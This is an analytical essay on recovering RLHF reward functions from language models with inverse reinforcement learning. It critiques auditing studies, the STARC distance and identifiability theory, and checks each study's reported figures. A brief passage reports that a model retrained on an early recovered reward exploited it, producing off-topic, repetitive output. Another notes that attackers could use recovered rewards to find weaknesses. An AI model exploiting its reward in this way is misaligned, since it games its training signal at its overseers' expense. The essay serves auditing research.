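The free choice of unit also complicates comparisons between reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if a reward puts every training pair in the right grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by any constant above 1 lowers its loss. It therefore adds a penalty on the size of the thresholds, which keeps the scores small. It reports that its method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and that the average size of an error fell by 87 per cent, from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret, because multiplying all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 0.13 would have achieved it without changing the order of any pair.

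## Recovering rewards from trained language models

Developers who train a language model with RLHF know which reward they used, but outsiders see only the finished model. Joselowitz and colleagues proposed that auditors use max-margin IRL to infer the reward from the model's outputs. They also warned that an attacker could use a recovered reward to look for weaknesses. To test the idea, they trained small models on a toxicity reward they had chosen, tried to recover it from the models' behaviour, and compared the result with the original.

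### A toy test with adjectives

The first test used a model that completes a sentence with an adjective. In 500 completions, it produced 151 toxic adjectives, 217 non-toxic ones and 132 words, mostly made-up, that were on neither of the researchers' lists. The researchers then trained it with RLHF. The reward was 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective, −0.5 for a toxic one, −0.3 for both together and 0 for anything else, with random noise added to the first three. Afterwards, 499 of 500 completions contained a non-toxic adjective and none contained a toxic one.

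To recover this reward, the researchers used 250 non-toxic sentences from the trained model and 250 toxic ones from the earlier model. The recovered reward reached a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92. If the test set had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, the reward correctly classified 92 per cent of one class and about 66 per cent of the other.

None of these pairs contains a made-up word, so they leave out part of what the training did. RLHF cut the made-up words from 132 to 1, and the true reward is 0.5 higher for a harmless adjective than for a made-up word, the same as the gap between a made-up word and a toxic adjective. The recovered reward still gives made-up words some score, but that score depends on where they lie in the embedding, and the data contain nothing that could correct it.

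### Two Pythia models

The main experiment used two models from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Both had already been trained on examples of helpful and harmless dialogue. The researchers took 2,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled by people for toxicity. They used the beginning of each comment as a prompt and trained the models with RLHF to continue it with less toxic but still relevant text. A toxicity classifier based on the language model RoBERTa supplied the true reward. Training took 600 steps for the smaller model and 12,000 for the larger one.

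For the IRL step, the researchers fitted a linear head on the models' frozen embeddings. They needed at most 60 batches, each with 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic examples from a pool of 1,500. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, the best reward recovered from the 70M model classified 80.4 per cent of test comments correctly, and the best from the 410M model classified 78.2 per cent correctly. In the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling version, these figures are 84.15 and 88.52 per cent.

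Both sets of figures need careful interpretation. In the first version, repeating the fit with identical settings gave accuracies from below 30 to above 80 per cent for the smaller model, and from about 30 to 70 per cent for the larger one. On balanced data, an accuracy of 30 per cent means that the reward mostly has the order backwards, which a badly placed cut-off alone could not cause. The researchers found their best rewards only after many attempts and saw no pattern that would have identified them in advance. They could identify the best ones because they had toxicity labels, which an auditor who didn't already know what the model had learned to avoid would lack.

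The appendix to the later version also implies lower accuracies than the main reported figures. The test set has 250 toxic and 250 harmless comments, so the accuracy is the average of the detection rates for toxic and harmless comments. The table includes two more rewards from models on which RLHF had hardly any effect.

| Recovered reward | Toxic comments correct | Harmless comments correct | Implied accuracy |
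|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 70M, weak RLHF | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 410M, weak RLHF | 18.4% | 97.6% | 58.0% |

The smaller model's 74.6 per cent is almost ten points below the reported 84.15. Neither 84.15 nor 88.52 per cent can be the accuracy of a single reward on these comments, because neither corresponds to a whole number out of 500. They could be averages over several runs, or come from other data.

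### The formula, the pseudocode and the pairs

The paper also does not explain how its minimum margin and penalty factor fit into the printed loss, which has a factor of 2 and no margin. Both are set to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which combination was used, and at least two are plausible. One is to multiply an ordinary hinge loss by the factor, which gives c·max(0, M − x). The factor would then have almost no effect, since the Adam optimiser rescales its own steps, and the margin would mainly set the unit of the reward. The other is to replace the 2 in the printed formula with 5 or 10, which brings back the risk of a zero reward.

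The pseudocode describes yet another procedure, Abbeel and Ng's loop, which is where the idea came from. The experiments used the pairwise fit instead. According to the paper, rerunning a language model for every update would take too much compute, so the researchers compared only two models, one from before RLHF and one from after it. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the list of alternatives never grows beyond one policy.

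The pairs were also probably not outputs of the two models, although the text says they were. According to the first version, about 7 per cent of the larger model's outputs on the Jigsaw prompts were toxic before RLHF. The researchers generated text at a temperature of zero, so each prompt always gives the same output, and 2,000 prompts would yield only about 135 toxic outputs. But the appendix reports results on 750 toxic and 750 harmless training texts, and its examples are Jigsaw comments. The researchers most likely fitted the reward to the labelled comments themselves, perhaps with the models' continuations attached.

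### The model's reward or a toxicity classifier

If the training texts were labelled comments, then human labels determined which text in each pair was o+, and only the embeddings came from the trained model. The result would be a toxicity classifier built on those embeddings, which could be accurate even if RLHF had taught the model something else.

Using real outputs would not remove the problem if researchers still chose them by toxicity. Suppose a developer trains a model only to write shorter sentences, and a fifth of its outputs are toxic both before and after training. Pairing toxic outputs from before training with harmless ones from after would produce a reward that penalises toxicity as well as length, even though training did not affect toxicity. To avoid this, researchers would have to pair the before and after outputs for each prompt, regardless of their content.

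The recovered 410M reward predicts the human labels better than it predicts the true reward it was supposed to recover. It matches the human label on 84.6 per cent of the test comments, but the appendix reports that it agrees with the true reward on only 72.0 per cent. In 14.6 per cent of cases it matches the human label and the true reward does not, and in the remaining 13.4 per cent the opposite holds. The true reward therefore matches the human label on 83.4 per cent of the comments, so a perfect copy of it would have scored slightly lower on the human labels than the recovered reward did.

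An agreement of 72.0 per cent is also only 7.8 points higher than a reward can get by labelling every comment harmless. The weak 70M reward in the table above does this and agrees with the true reward 64.2 per cent of the time, because the true reward labels most comments harmless too. Some of the recovered reward's disagreement with the true reward comes from the cut-off, which pairs cannot determine. The recovered reward labels 61 per cent of the comments as toxic and the true reward only 36 per cent, so moving the cut-off might bring them closer.

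The recovered scores don't match the true scores well either. The first version of the paper tracked the correlation between them over 30 epochs for the 70M model. Accuracy tended to rise, but the correlation stayed low and unstable. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that correlation is not enough to judge a recovered reward. They may be right, but one would also expect a low correlation if the reward separates the two classes without reproducing the differences within each class.

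The researchers also rewrote some comments and scored both versions. The first two rows below show a polite explanation of Wikipedia's deletion rules and a paraphrase of it. The other two show a demand to stop editing a page, first with an insult at the end and then without it.

| Text | True reward | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite explanation | 5.21 | 14.29 | 18.28 |
| Paraphrase | 5.28 | 6.62 | 7.75 |
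| Demand with insult | 1.28 | 1.37 | −8.74 |
| Demand without insult | 4.13 | 1.39 | −2.27 |

The paraphrase left the true reward almost unchanged but more than halved both recovered ones. Removing the insult raised the true reward by almost 3 points but the 70M reward by only 0.02. The 410M reward changed when the insult was removed, but it was negative even for the version without one. These are a few hard examples, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

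A more direct comparison is possible for anyone who has both models. It uses the same link between rewards and probabilities as Diffusion-DRO:

R(o) = β log( π_after(o) / π_before(o) ) + a constant for each prompt

Here β is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β = 0.1, an output whose probability doubled during RLHF has a reward 0.07 higher than one whose probability stayed the same. This formula needs no toxicity labels or margin, but it assumes that RLHF found the best policy. It would be a useful baseline for IRL, because any large difference between the two sets of rewards would show what the chosen pairs had added or left out. Auditors of commercial models can rarely use the formula and would have trouble with the pairwise method too, because both need the model from before RLHF.

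### Retraining with the recovered reward

If a recovered reward is a good substitute for the true one, training the original model on either should have similar effects. The first version of the paper reports this test on the Jigsaw prompts and RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence beginnings for measuring toxic continuations.

| Model | Training | Toxicity ratio, Jigsaw | Mean toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity probability, RealToxicityPrompts |
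|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Before RLHF | 0.0559 | 0.157 | 12.38% |
| 70M | True reward | 0.0358 | 0.110 | 4.13% |
| 70M | Recovered reward | 0.0264 | 0.081 | 3.49% |
| 410M | Before RLHF | 0.0677 | 0.255 | 23.65% |
| 410M | True reward | 0.0584 | 0.252 | 23.49% |
| 410M | Recovered reward | 0.0625 | 0.265 | 24.71% |

For the 70M model, the recovered reward reduced toxicity on all three measures, and by more than the true reward did. It can clearly be used to make a small model less toxic. The larger reduction doesn't mean the recovery was better, however, because a faithful copy should have reproduced the original result. The toxicity measures also don't show whether the continuations were still relevant, which was part of the original objective.

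The 410M results are weak. Joselowitz and colleagues write that the retrained model does better than the model before RLHF, but this holds only on the Jigsaw prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, it is slightly more toxic than the pre-RLHF model. The true reward had barely changed the larger model on those prompts either, so there was little improvement for a recovered reward to reproduce.

### When RLHF has hardly changed the model

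The researchers also applied the method to models for which RLHF had failed, meaning that it barely changed the toxicity scores of most of their outputs. The recovered rewards were nearly useless, as the last two rows of the accuracy table show. On the paper's example texts, all scores from the 70M reward were between 422 and 429, and all scores from the 410M reward were between 192 and 193, however abusive the text was. Adding random noise to these rewards did not change their accuracy, because the scores were so large.

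Joselowitz and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of contrast between the two models. That explanation makes sense if the pairs are model outputs, because when both models give nearly the same answer to a prompt, the feature difference h(o+) − h(o−) is close to zero and the remainder has little to do with toxicity. It makes less sense if the pairs are labelled comments, since the labels provide the contrast no matter how little RLHF achieved. Either the weak experiments used different data from the others, or something else went wrong in the fit.

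If a recovered reward scores every output as harmless, an auditor cannot tell from the scores alone whether the developer never trained against toxicity, the training failed, or the method failed to fit the reward correctly.

### Extra weight for failures

In October 2025, the same group at Imperial College London published a second method in *Learning from Failures*. The researchers observe that most pairs are easy and teach a reward model little, so they give extra weight to what they call failures, pairs that the current reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally.

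The reward has two heads that add up:

R(o) = θ_D·h(o) + b_D + θ_F·h(o) + b_F

The first head, with weights θ_D, learns from all pairs. The second, with weights θ_F, corrects it on the failures. At each step the algorithm computes the score differences in a batch, marks those below a threshold as failures, and minimises

L_base + λ L_fail + (λ/2)‖θ_F‖²

L_base is either a hinge loss with a margin of 0.8 (max-margin IRL) or a logistic loss (maximum-entropy IRL). L_fail is the same loss on a sample of the failures, but with a larger margin or, for the logistic loss, a steeper curve. The correction starts strong and is gradually removed, as the weight λ shrinks from 10 during training and the share of pairs that count as failures falls from 20 per cent to none over 100 rounds.

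A larger margin for some pairs can change the ranking, as it did when the margin for the tenant's pair A rose to 3. Whether this improves the ranking depends on whether the failures reflect real preferences or noise.

In the formula as printed, both heads are linear functions of h(o), so their sum is also linear, with weights θ_D + θ_F, and the second head cannot express any reward that the first could not. It can therefore affect only the course of training, for example through the separate penalty on θ_F. In the experiments, however, the researchers used a nonlinear two-layer neural network on top of embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small separate sentence encoder. With such networks, two heads can represent rewards that a single head cannot. Because the encoder is separate, the recovered reward depends only on the text of the outputs, and no longer on the internal representations of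 the model under study.

There are two ways to identify failures. The self-supervised variant uses only the score differences. The other variant also uses toxicity labels, and counts a pair as a failure when the reward puts one of its texts on the wrong side of zero. (The pseudocode reverses this test for o−, so that it would mark the texts classified correctly. This is presumably a misprint.)

These pairs are closer to what an audit requires than those of the first study. For each prompt, the researchers generated one output from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it, and always marked the second as preferred. This produced 20,000 pairs for each model, from prompts with high toxicity scores. The researchers did not select the outputs by toxicity, so some pairs contain two harmless texts, and in others the preferred text may be the more toxic one. A reward that measured toxicity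 perfectly would score the two harmless texts equally and would score the more toxic text lower even when it was marked as preferred. The method would count both results as failures and give the most weight to the pairs that are least informative about toxicity. The researchers acknowledge that using the score difference can misclassify an ambiguous preference as an error.

Every method recovered the toxicity reward less well when few pairs had a toxic o− and a non-toxic o+, and the failure-aware method could then do worse than the ordinary ones. The failure-aware method improved fastest as the share of such pairs increased. The researchers recommend collecting enough of these pairs, but this requires knowing that the training was about toxicity.

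### The STARC distance

The researchers compared the recovered scores with the true ones using a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison). Subtracting one list of rewards from another would not show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its exact opposite are close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

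Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solved this in three steps. The first replaces each reward R with a standard version c(R) that removes differences with no effect on the order of policies. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ. Another is shifting reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected reward. The second step divides c(R) by its norm, which removes the scale. The third measures the distance between the results:

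d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) )

Here n is a norm and m is a distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that it limits the damage from using the wrong reward. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then moving from π₁ to π₂ can lower the value under R₁ by at most

U · (highest value under R₁ − lowest value under R₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

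where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such move really does cost a lot. In tests on small random MDPs with 49,152 pairs of rewards, a version that used absolute differences throughout had a correlation of 0.873 with the value actually lost.

When a model gives one output per prompt and the episode then ends, the first step becomes simple. The value of a prompt under a reference policy is the average reward of that policy's outputs, and one standard version of the reward subtracts this average separately for each prompt. *Learning from Failures* simplifies further, and subtracts a single average over all the sampled outputs. If r is the list of scores and r̄ its mean, the formula is

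STARC = ‖ŝ − s‖₁, where s = (r − r̄)/‖r − r̄‖₁

and ŝ is the same expression for the recovered scores. The result lies between 0 and 2. For example, suppose the true scores of four texts are 5, 3, −1 and −3, and the recovered ones are 10, 10, −6 and −6. After centring and scaling, the true scores become 1/3, 1/6, −1/6 and −1/3, and the recovered ones become 1/4, 1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. The distance is 1/3, even though both rewards separate the first two texts from the last two perfectly.

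This version does not inherit the guarantees of Skalse and colleagues. It covers only the sampled outputs, whereas a policy trained on the reward will look for others. It also penalises harmless differences, such as a bonus that every answer to a given prompt receives. An appendix to *Learning from Failures* gives a different formula, the mean squared error after rescaling and shifting the true scores to fit the recovered ones:

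min over a > 0 and b of (1/N) Σ_i ( r̂_i − (a·r_i + b) )²

This one would be a poor choice because, for a reward that gives every text the same score, shrinking a could bring the formula's value arbitrarily close to zero. The least informative reward would then look like the best. The main text labels its measure with the norms from the first formula, so the results probably use that formula.

### Six methods compared

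The table gives results for Pythia-410M on held-out preference pairs. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Higher F1 and AUC are better, as is a lower STARC distance.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.001 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
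| Maximum-entropy | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.885 ± 0.002 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.749 ± 0.007 | 0.904 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 ± 0.004 | 0.909 ± 0.004 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Max-margin, self-supervised failures | 0.770 ± 0.005 | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum-entropy, self-supervised failures | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.922 ± 0.001 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

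In *Learning from Failures*, the table gives the two self-supervised variants the highest STARC distances, although the text says the self-supervised variant has the lowest, up to 24 per cent below the ordinary methods. One of these distances is 0.850, which is 24 per cent above the 0.686 of ordinary max-margin IRL. The lowest distance, 0.628, comes from a variant that used toxicity labels to find failures, although the abstract presents the method as needing no external supervision. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, distances of 0.628, 0.686 and 0.850 would correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.80, 0.76 and 0.64.

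The text also reports less variation between runs, which it takes as a sign that failures make the reward less ambiguous. For the STARC distance, the table again shows the opposite, since every failure-aware variant varies more than both ordinary methods. (A theorem in the paper on the set of possible rewards is a separate matter.)

The self-supervised maximum-entropy variant does improve classification, at least on these data, and has the best F1 and AUC by a clear margin. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, its accuracy was 82.5 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. It correctly classified 1,001 comments that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL got wrong, and the reverse was true of 457. It also did better on each of four kinds of toxicity, though for threats the advantage was only 31 comments to 24.

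A reward can become a better classifier while moving further from the true reward, probably because the self-supervised method pushes apart the scores of outputs that the true reward rates almost equally. If two harmless outputs have true scores of 5.2 and 5.0, the method may separate them using whatever distinguishes the two models' outputs, such as length or topic. This can sharpen the boundary between the classes while distorting the scores within them, as in the four-text example above. The variants that use labels also give extra weight to pairs the reward misclassifies by toxicity, which may keep their rewards closer to the true scores.

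In the retraining test, the researchers used SmolLM2-360M, another small open model. After 100 epochs, about 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward. The new method closed about three-fifths of the gap between standard IRL and the true reward. This is probably the best evidence in its favour, because it measures the effect of training a model on the reward. However, the STARC distances come from a different model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward with a high distance can still work well in training. The researchers also did not include the earlier study's asymmetric loss among the baselines, so their results do not replicate that study.

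They also compared four base models with up to 410 million parameters, using five runs for each. Accuracy and STARC improved up to 360 million parameters, then got slightly worse at 410 million. They drew no conclusion about larger models from this.

### Larger models and helpfulness

In their next study, *The Alignment Auditor* (ICLR 2026), Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) replaced the max-margin method with a Bayesian one and tried larger models. They kept a linear reward on the model's frozen embeddings, but used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

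On toxicity, the recovered rewards generally improved with model size, up to Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between the average scores of toxic and harmless texts was 1.3 standard deviations for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 1.8 for the 8B model. The first study did not show this pattern, since its 410M model had the lower accuracy of the two models in the 2024 version and the higher accuracy in the 2025 version.

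Bou and colleagues also tried a second objective, helpfulness, with another reward model as the true reward. The recovered reward ordered 72.5 per cent of pairs correctly for the one-billion model and 72.9 per cent for the eight-billion model, where guessing would give 50. The method therefore works beyond toxicity, but the larger model did hardly any better. One reason may be that the outputs were only about 20 tokens long, which is enough for an insult but often too short for a helpful answer.

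The retraining results show that a reward can look acceptable on pairs and still fail when used to train a model. The model retrained with the first round's reward learned to exploit it. Its outputs went off topic, repeated themselves or broke off, and it ended up more toxic than models retrained with later rewards. Averaged over five runs, the rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first round uses only a fifth of the pairs, so the later rewards may work better simply because they use more data.

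The researchers attribute the improvement to a narrower distribution over rewards, and report that five rounds shrank it far more than one round did, at similar accuracy. In exact Bayesian inference, however, splitting the data into batches does not change the final distribution. If both runs used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation, not from more information about the reward.

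The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's score and the distance of its embedding from the training data, and conclude that the method can flag texts on which its reward is unreliable. But a linear reward largely guarantees such a correlation, because the variance of the score is a weighted sum of the squared features and grows with distance from the average training text, whatever the reward has learned. The method will therefore flag texts far from the training data but miss texts the reward misjudges if they resemble that data.

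All three studies come from the same group, so replication by other researchers would be valuable. Other recent work on IRL for language models often has a different goal. For example, Cheng and colleagues use it to train new safety rewards from demonstrations rather than recover the reward behind an existing model.

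## What the data leave undetermined

A margin rule chooses one reward from all those that fit the data, but it does not show that this reward is the true one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh draw the rewards that fit some observed behaviour as a region. A selection rule picks a point in this region, and a second experiment may rule that point out. In the cyclist example, Ng and Russell's loop chose weights of (−1, −1). If the bridge now stood open every morning and she switched to the main road, her switch would refute those weights, even though the rule had worked as intended.

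*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how large this region is for different kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, and assumes that the observer has unlimited data and a correct model of where they come from. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the observer can't tell the two rewards apart. This is harmless if the observer only wants some result g(R), such as an optimal policy, and rewards with the same f always have the same g. For the cyclist, (−1, −1) and (−1, −2) are interchangeable for planning her usual mornings, but not for mornings when the bridge is always open.

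### Changes that demonstrations cannot reveal

Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is the potential function. Potential shaping is one of the changes that do not affect the STARC distance.

Along a trajectory, the discounted potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, so the return of every trajectory from s₀ changes by the same amount.

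For example, suppose the cyclist's weights are (−1, −1), so that the main road gives her a reward of −2. Let Φ be −2 on the main road and 0 everywhere else. The new reward subtracts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when she turns onto the road and adds back the 2 when she leaves it. The route is worth −1.8 under both rewards. Someone observing her behaviour cannot tell whether she dislikes being on the road or turning onto it.

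Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 5 to the reward at every step. This works only if the process never ends, because the potential of a terminal state must be zero. In the mountain-car task, where the episode stops at the goal, adding 2 to every step would change the reward from −1 to +1, and the optimal policy would be to never reach the goal.

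Optimal behaviour leaves even more open. Skalse and colleagues prove that it is compatible with a new reward R′ exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, where s′ is the next state, with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. Ψ is the value function under the new reward. The actions that the expert rejects can be worse by any amount, so the main road might cost the cyclist 2 or 200.

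A noisy expert reveals more about the reward. If the probability of each action depends on its value in a known way, as in maximum-entropy IRL, the frequency of mistakes shows how much value they lose. This fixes the scale of the reward, and Skalse and colleagues find that only two kinds of change to the reward then leave the behaviour the same. These are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its expected reward. If the observer does not know the noise level, the scale is undetermined again, because large rewards with a lot of noise produce the same behaviour as small rewards with little noise.

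Moving reward between next states can make predictions wrong in a changed environment, even when it leaves expected reward the same in the original one. Suppose an observer adds x to the reward for going straight from the canal path to the office and subtracts x from the reward for having to stop at the bridge. Each happens on half of all mornings, so the canal's expected reward stays the same. If the bridge is now always open, so that the cyclist always has to stop, the canal is worth −1.71 − 0.9x. The main road is worth −1.8, so she keeps to the canal if x = 0 but takes the main road if x = 1, when the canal is worth −2.61. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward learned from such data could imply any expected reward. Their result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, so it does not apply to the methods in the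 earlier sections whose rewards depend on the state alone.

### Changes that pairs cannot reveal

The offset b cancels in every pair, so pairs cannot determine the zero point that would separate good outputs from bad ones. Training on pairs therefore does not move b from its starting value.

The recovered toxicity rewards illustrate this. Joselowitz and colleagues report that their 70M reward gave harmless comments an average score of 11.06 and toxic comments 1.07, so the typical toxic comment scored above zero. (The paper's text swaps the labels of these two figures, but its discussion shows which is which.) The standard deviations were 5.78 and 4.89, respectively. If the scores were roughly normal, a cut-off at zero would catch about 41 per cent of toxic comments, while a cut-off at 6 would catch about 84 per cent and still pass about 81 per cent of harmless ones. The 410M reward's averages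 were 7.10 and −18.63, which fall on either side of zero, but the pairs do not determine where zero lies relative to the scores.

Researchers therefore have to use other information. Bou and colleagues choose their toxicity cut-off using a separate validation set of individually labelled texts. *Learning from Failures* uses the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on the training set.

When both outputs in every pair answer the same prompt, a different constant added to the reward for each prompt also cancels. If the tenant compares letters about her boiler only with one another, and does the same with letters about her rent, adding 100 to the score of every boiler letter changes no comparison. This doesn't affect a developer who uses the reward only to choose among answers to one prompt, but it can change which outputs pass when a developer applies a single cut-off to all of them.

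With a linear reward, the pairs also don't constrain the weights of features on which the two outputs never differ. If both letters in each pair contain the same number of exclamation marks, any weight on exclamation marks fits the data equally well. More generally, adding a vector v to the weights changes no score difference if v·d_n = 0 for every feature difference d_n. With fewer pairs than features, such vectors always exist. The shortest weight vector has no component in these directions, so a max-margin method gives exclamation marks a weight of zero. An auditor can't infer from this that the tenant is indifferent to them.

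### Why noisy comparisons can be more informative

Skalse and colleagues also study comparisons of trajectories with several steps. The table lists what would remain undetermined even with unlimited data. It omits the rewards of transitions that can never occur, which none of these data sources determines.

| Data | What can still change | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
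|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, including all ties | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisy policy, known noise level | Potential shaping; reward moved between possible next states | Yes |
| Total reward of every full trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
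| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing else | Yes |
| Perfect comparisons of fragments of any length | Always the scale; in some environments, more than the scale | Not always |

Comparisons of full trajectories leave an additive constant undetermined, as comparisons of two texts do. Comparisons of fragments determine it because they include comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. One could similarly ask the tenant whether she would rather send a given letter or send nothing. If sending nothing scores zero by definition, her answers locate the zero point.

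A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options. Suppose the judge compares three of the cyclist's possible trips, which are the canal with the bridge closed to boats, the main road, and the canal with the bridge open for boats. Their values are −1.8, −2.7 and −3.42 under weights of (−1, −2), and −2.7, −3.6 and −5.13 under weights of (−1, −3). The order is the same, so perfect comparisons of these trips cannot distinguish the two sets of weights. But the cyclist has to choose a route before she knows whether the bridge will be open for boats. The canal's average value is −2.61 under the first set and −3.92 under the second, so the canal is the better choice under the first set and the main road is better under the second.

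If she instead made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, she would prefer the main road to the canal with an open bridge 67 per cent of the time under the first set of weights and 82 per cent under the second. With enough comparisons, an observer could tell the two sets apart. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage holds only if the noise has the assumed form. If people misjudge some kinds of trip more often than others, an observer will infer the wrong sizes from the frequencies.

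When RLHF penalizes changes to a language model, the result depends on the sizes of the score differences between outputs as well as on how the scores rank them. A max-margin method produces these sizes, but they depend on the margin and the norm as well as on which output is preferred in each pair.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts. They call the scale and the constant representational, because these are only a choice of units: rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment. The rest is experimental. It comes from having watched the agent in too few situations, and more experiments can reduce it. (No experiment can exclude the zero reward, so their definition of success ignores agents who are indifferent to everything.)

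Suppose, for example, that the cyclist dislikes both traffic and travelling, and let r be her dislike of travelling divided by her dislike of traffic. Her true r is 2. If the bridge is open on a share q of mornings, she takes the canal as long as r is at most 1.11/q. An experimenter who controls the bridge and tells her q can narrow down r by repeatedly halving the interval for q.

| Mornings with the bridge open | Canal is optimal if r is at most | Her choice | Remaining range of r |
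|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.22 | Canal | 0 to 2.22 |
| 100% | 1.11 | Main road | 1.11 to 2.22 |
| 75% | 1.48 | Main road | 1.48 to 2.22 |
| 62.5% | 1.78 | Main road | 1.78 to 2.22 |
| 56.25% | 1.98 | Main road | 1.98 to 2.22 |

About ten experiments would locate, to within a thousandth, the q at which she switches. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the whole reward, up to scale and a constant. They also show that an observer limited to a fixed list of environments can do close to the best possible by always picking the one expected to add the most new information.

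These results assume that the agent is optimal in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state. The second assumption excludes the kind of change that made the cyclist's behaviour unpredictable when the bridge was open. Skalse and colleagues also expect data from several environments to help. They are less hopeful about combining different kinds of data from one environment, because most kinds leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined.

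An auditor of a language model can choose the prompts but cannot change how words follow one another. A prompt helps narrow the set of rewards if it produces a pair whose feature difference points in a new direction. Twenty thousand prompts chosen for their toxicity may therefore help less than a few hundred on other subjects.

### Sixty rewards from one training run

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 epochs of a run on the 70M model. Eight of the 60 rewards had an F1 score above 0.80 but assigned reward scores differently to toxic and harmless comments. The researchers describe three as penalising toxicity more heavily, three as rewarding harmless text more heavily, and two as focusing on overall precision. They regard this variety as a strength because they think it reflects the variability of human preferences and lets a developer choose the reward that suits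 the task or combine several.

The variety among the 60 rewards in this experiment cannot reflect differences between people, because all of them come from the same data and the same training run, stopped at different points. The RLHF that the method was supposed to explain also used a single reward, so at most one ranking of the outputs could be right.

Some of the differences between rewards may have no effect on behaviour. Suppose one reward gives toxic comments an average of −8 and harmless ones an average of 2, and a second reward adds 6 to every score, making the averages −2 and 8. Both rank every pair of outputs the same way and would have the same effect in RLHF, even though the first seems to punish toxicity and the second to reward harmlessness. The data cannot determine the added constant, so it is no basis for calling one reward more conservative than the other.

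Other differences could matter. Two classifiers that are each right 80 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 40 per cent of texts, so rewards with similar F1 scores need not be similar. Some of that disagreement is ordinary error, which better training might remove, and some is ambiguity that would remain even with a perfect fit. (The researchers also show seven poor rewards with an F1 of 0.69, from a model on which RLHF had failed. Assigning every comment in a balanced test to the positive class already gives 0.67.)

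Keeping several rewards is still better than keeping one if the auditor uses them to find texts that they score differently. The rewards should come from separate runs with different data or starting points, and the auditor should put them on a common scale so that the reward with the largest scores doesn't dominate any average. Choosing one reward is reasonable for a developer who wants to train a new model, but it teaches an auditor nothing more about the existing model.

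### Stricter margins on failures

*Learning from Failures* presents a theorem that its method reduces the ambiguity. The feasible set contains all weight vectors θ that meet the margin M on every pair. The method requires a larger margin M_fail on the pairs it counts as failures. Any θ that meets the larger margin also meets the smaller one, so the new feasible set lies inside the old one. This part is correct, and the larger margin does exclude some θ.

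However, without a bound on the norm of θ, a stricter margin rules out no ranking. If θ puts every pair in the right order and its smallest score difference is 0.1, then 30θ meets a margin of 3 on all pairs and ranks all outputs as θ does. The stricter margin therefore excludes only rewards that can be scaled up to meet it. According to an appendix to the paper, one can rescale the margin along with θ without affecting the solution.

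The stricter margins can change which reward the method selects, but they add no evidence about which reward is true, because the pairs already included the failures.

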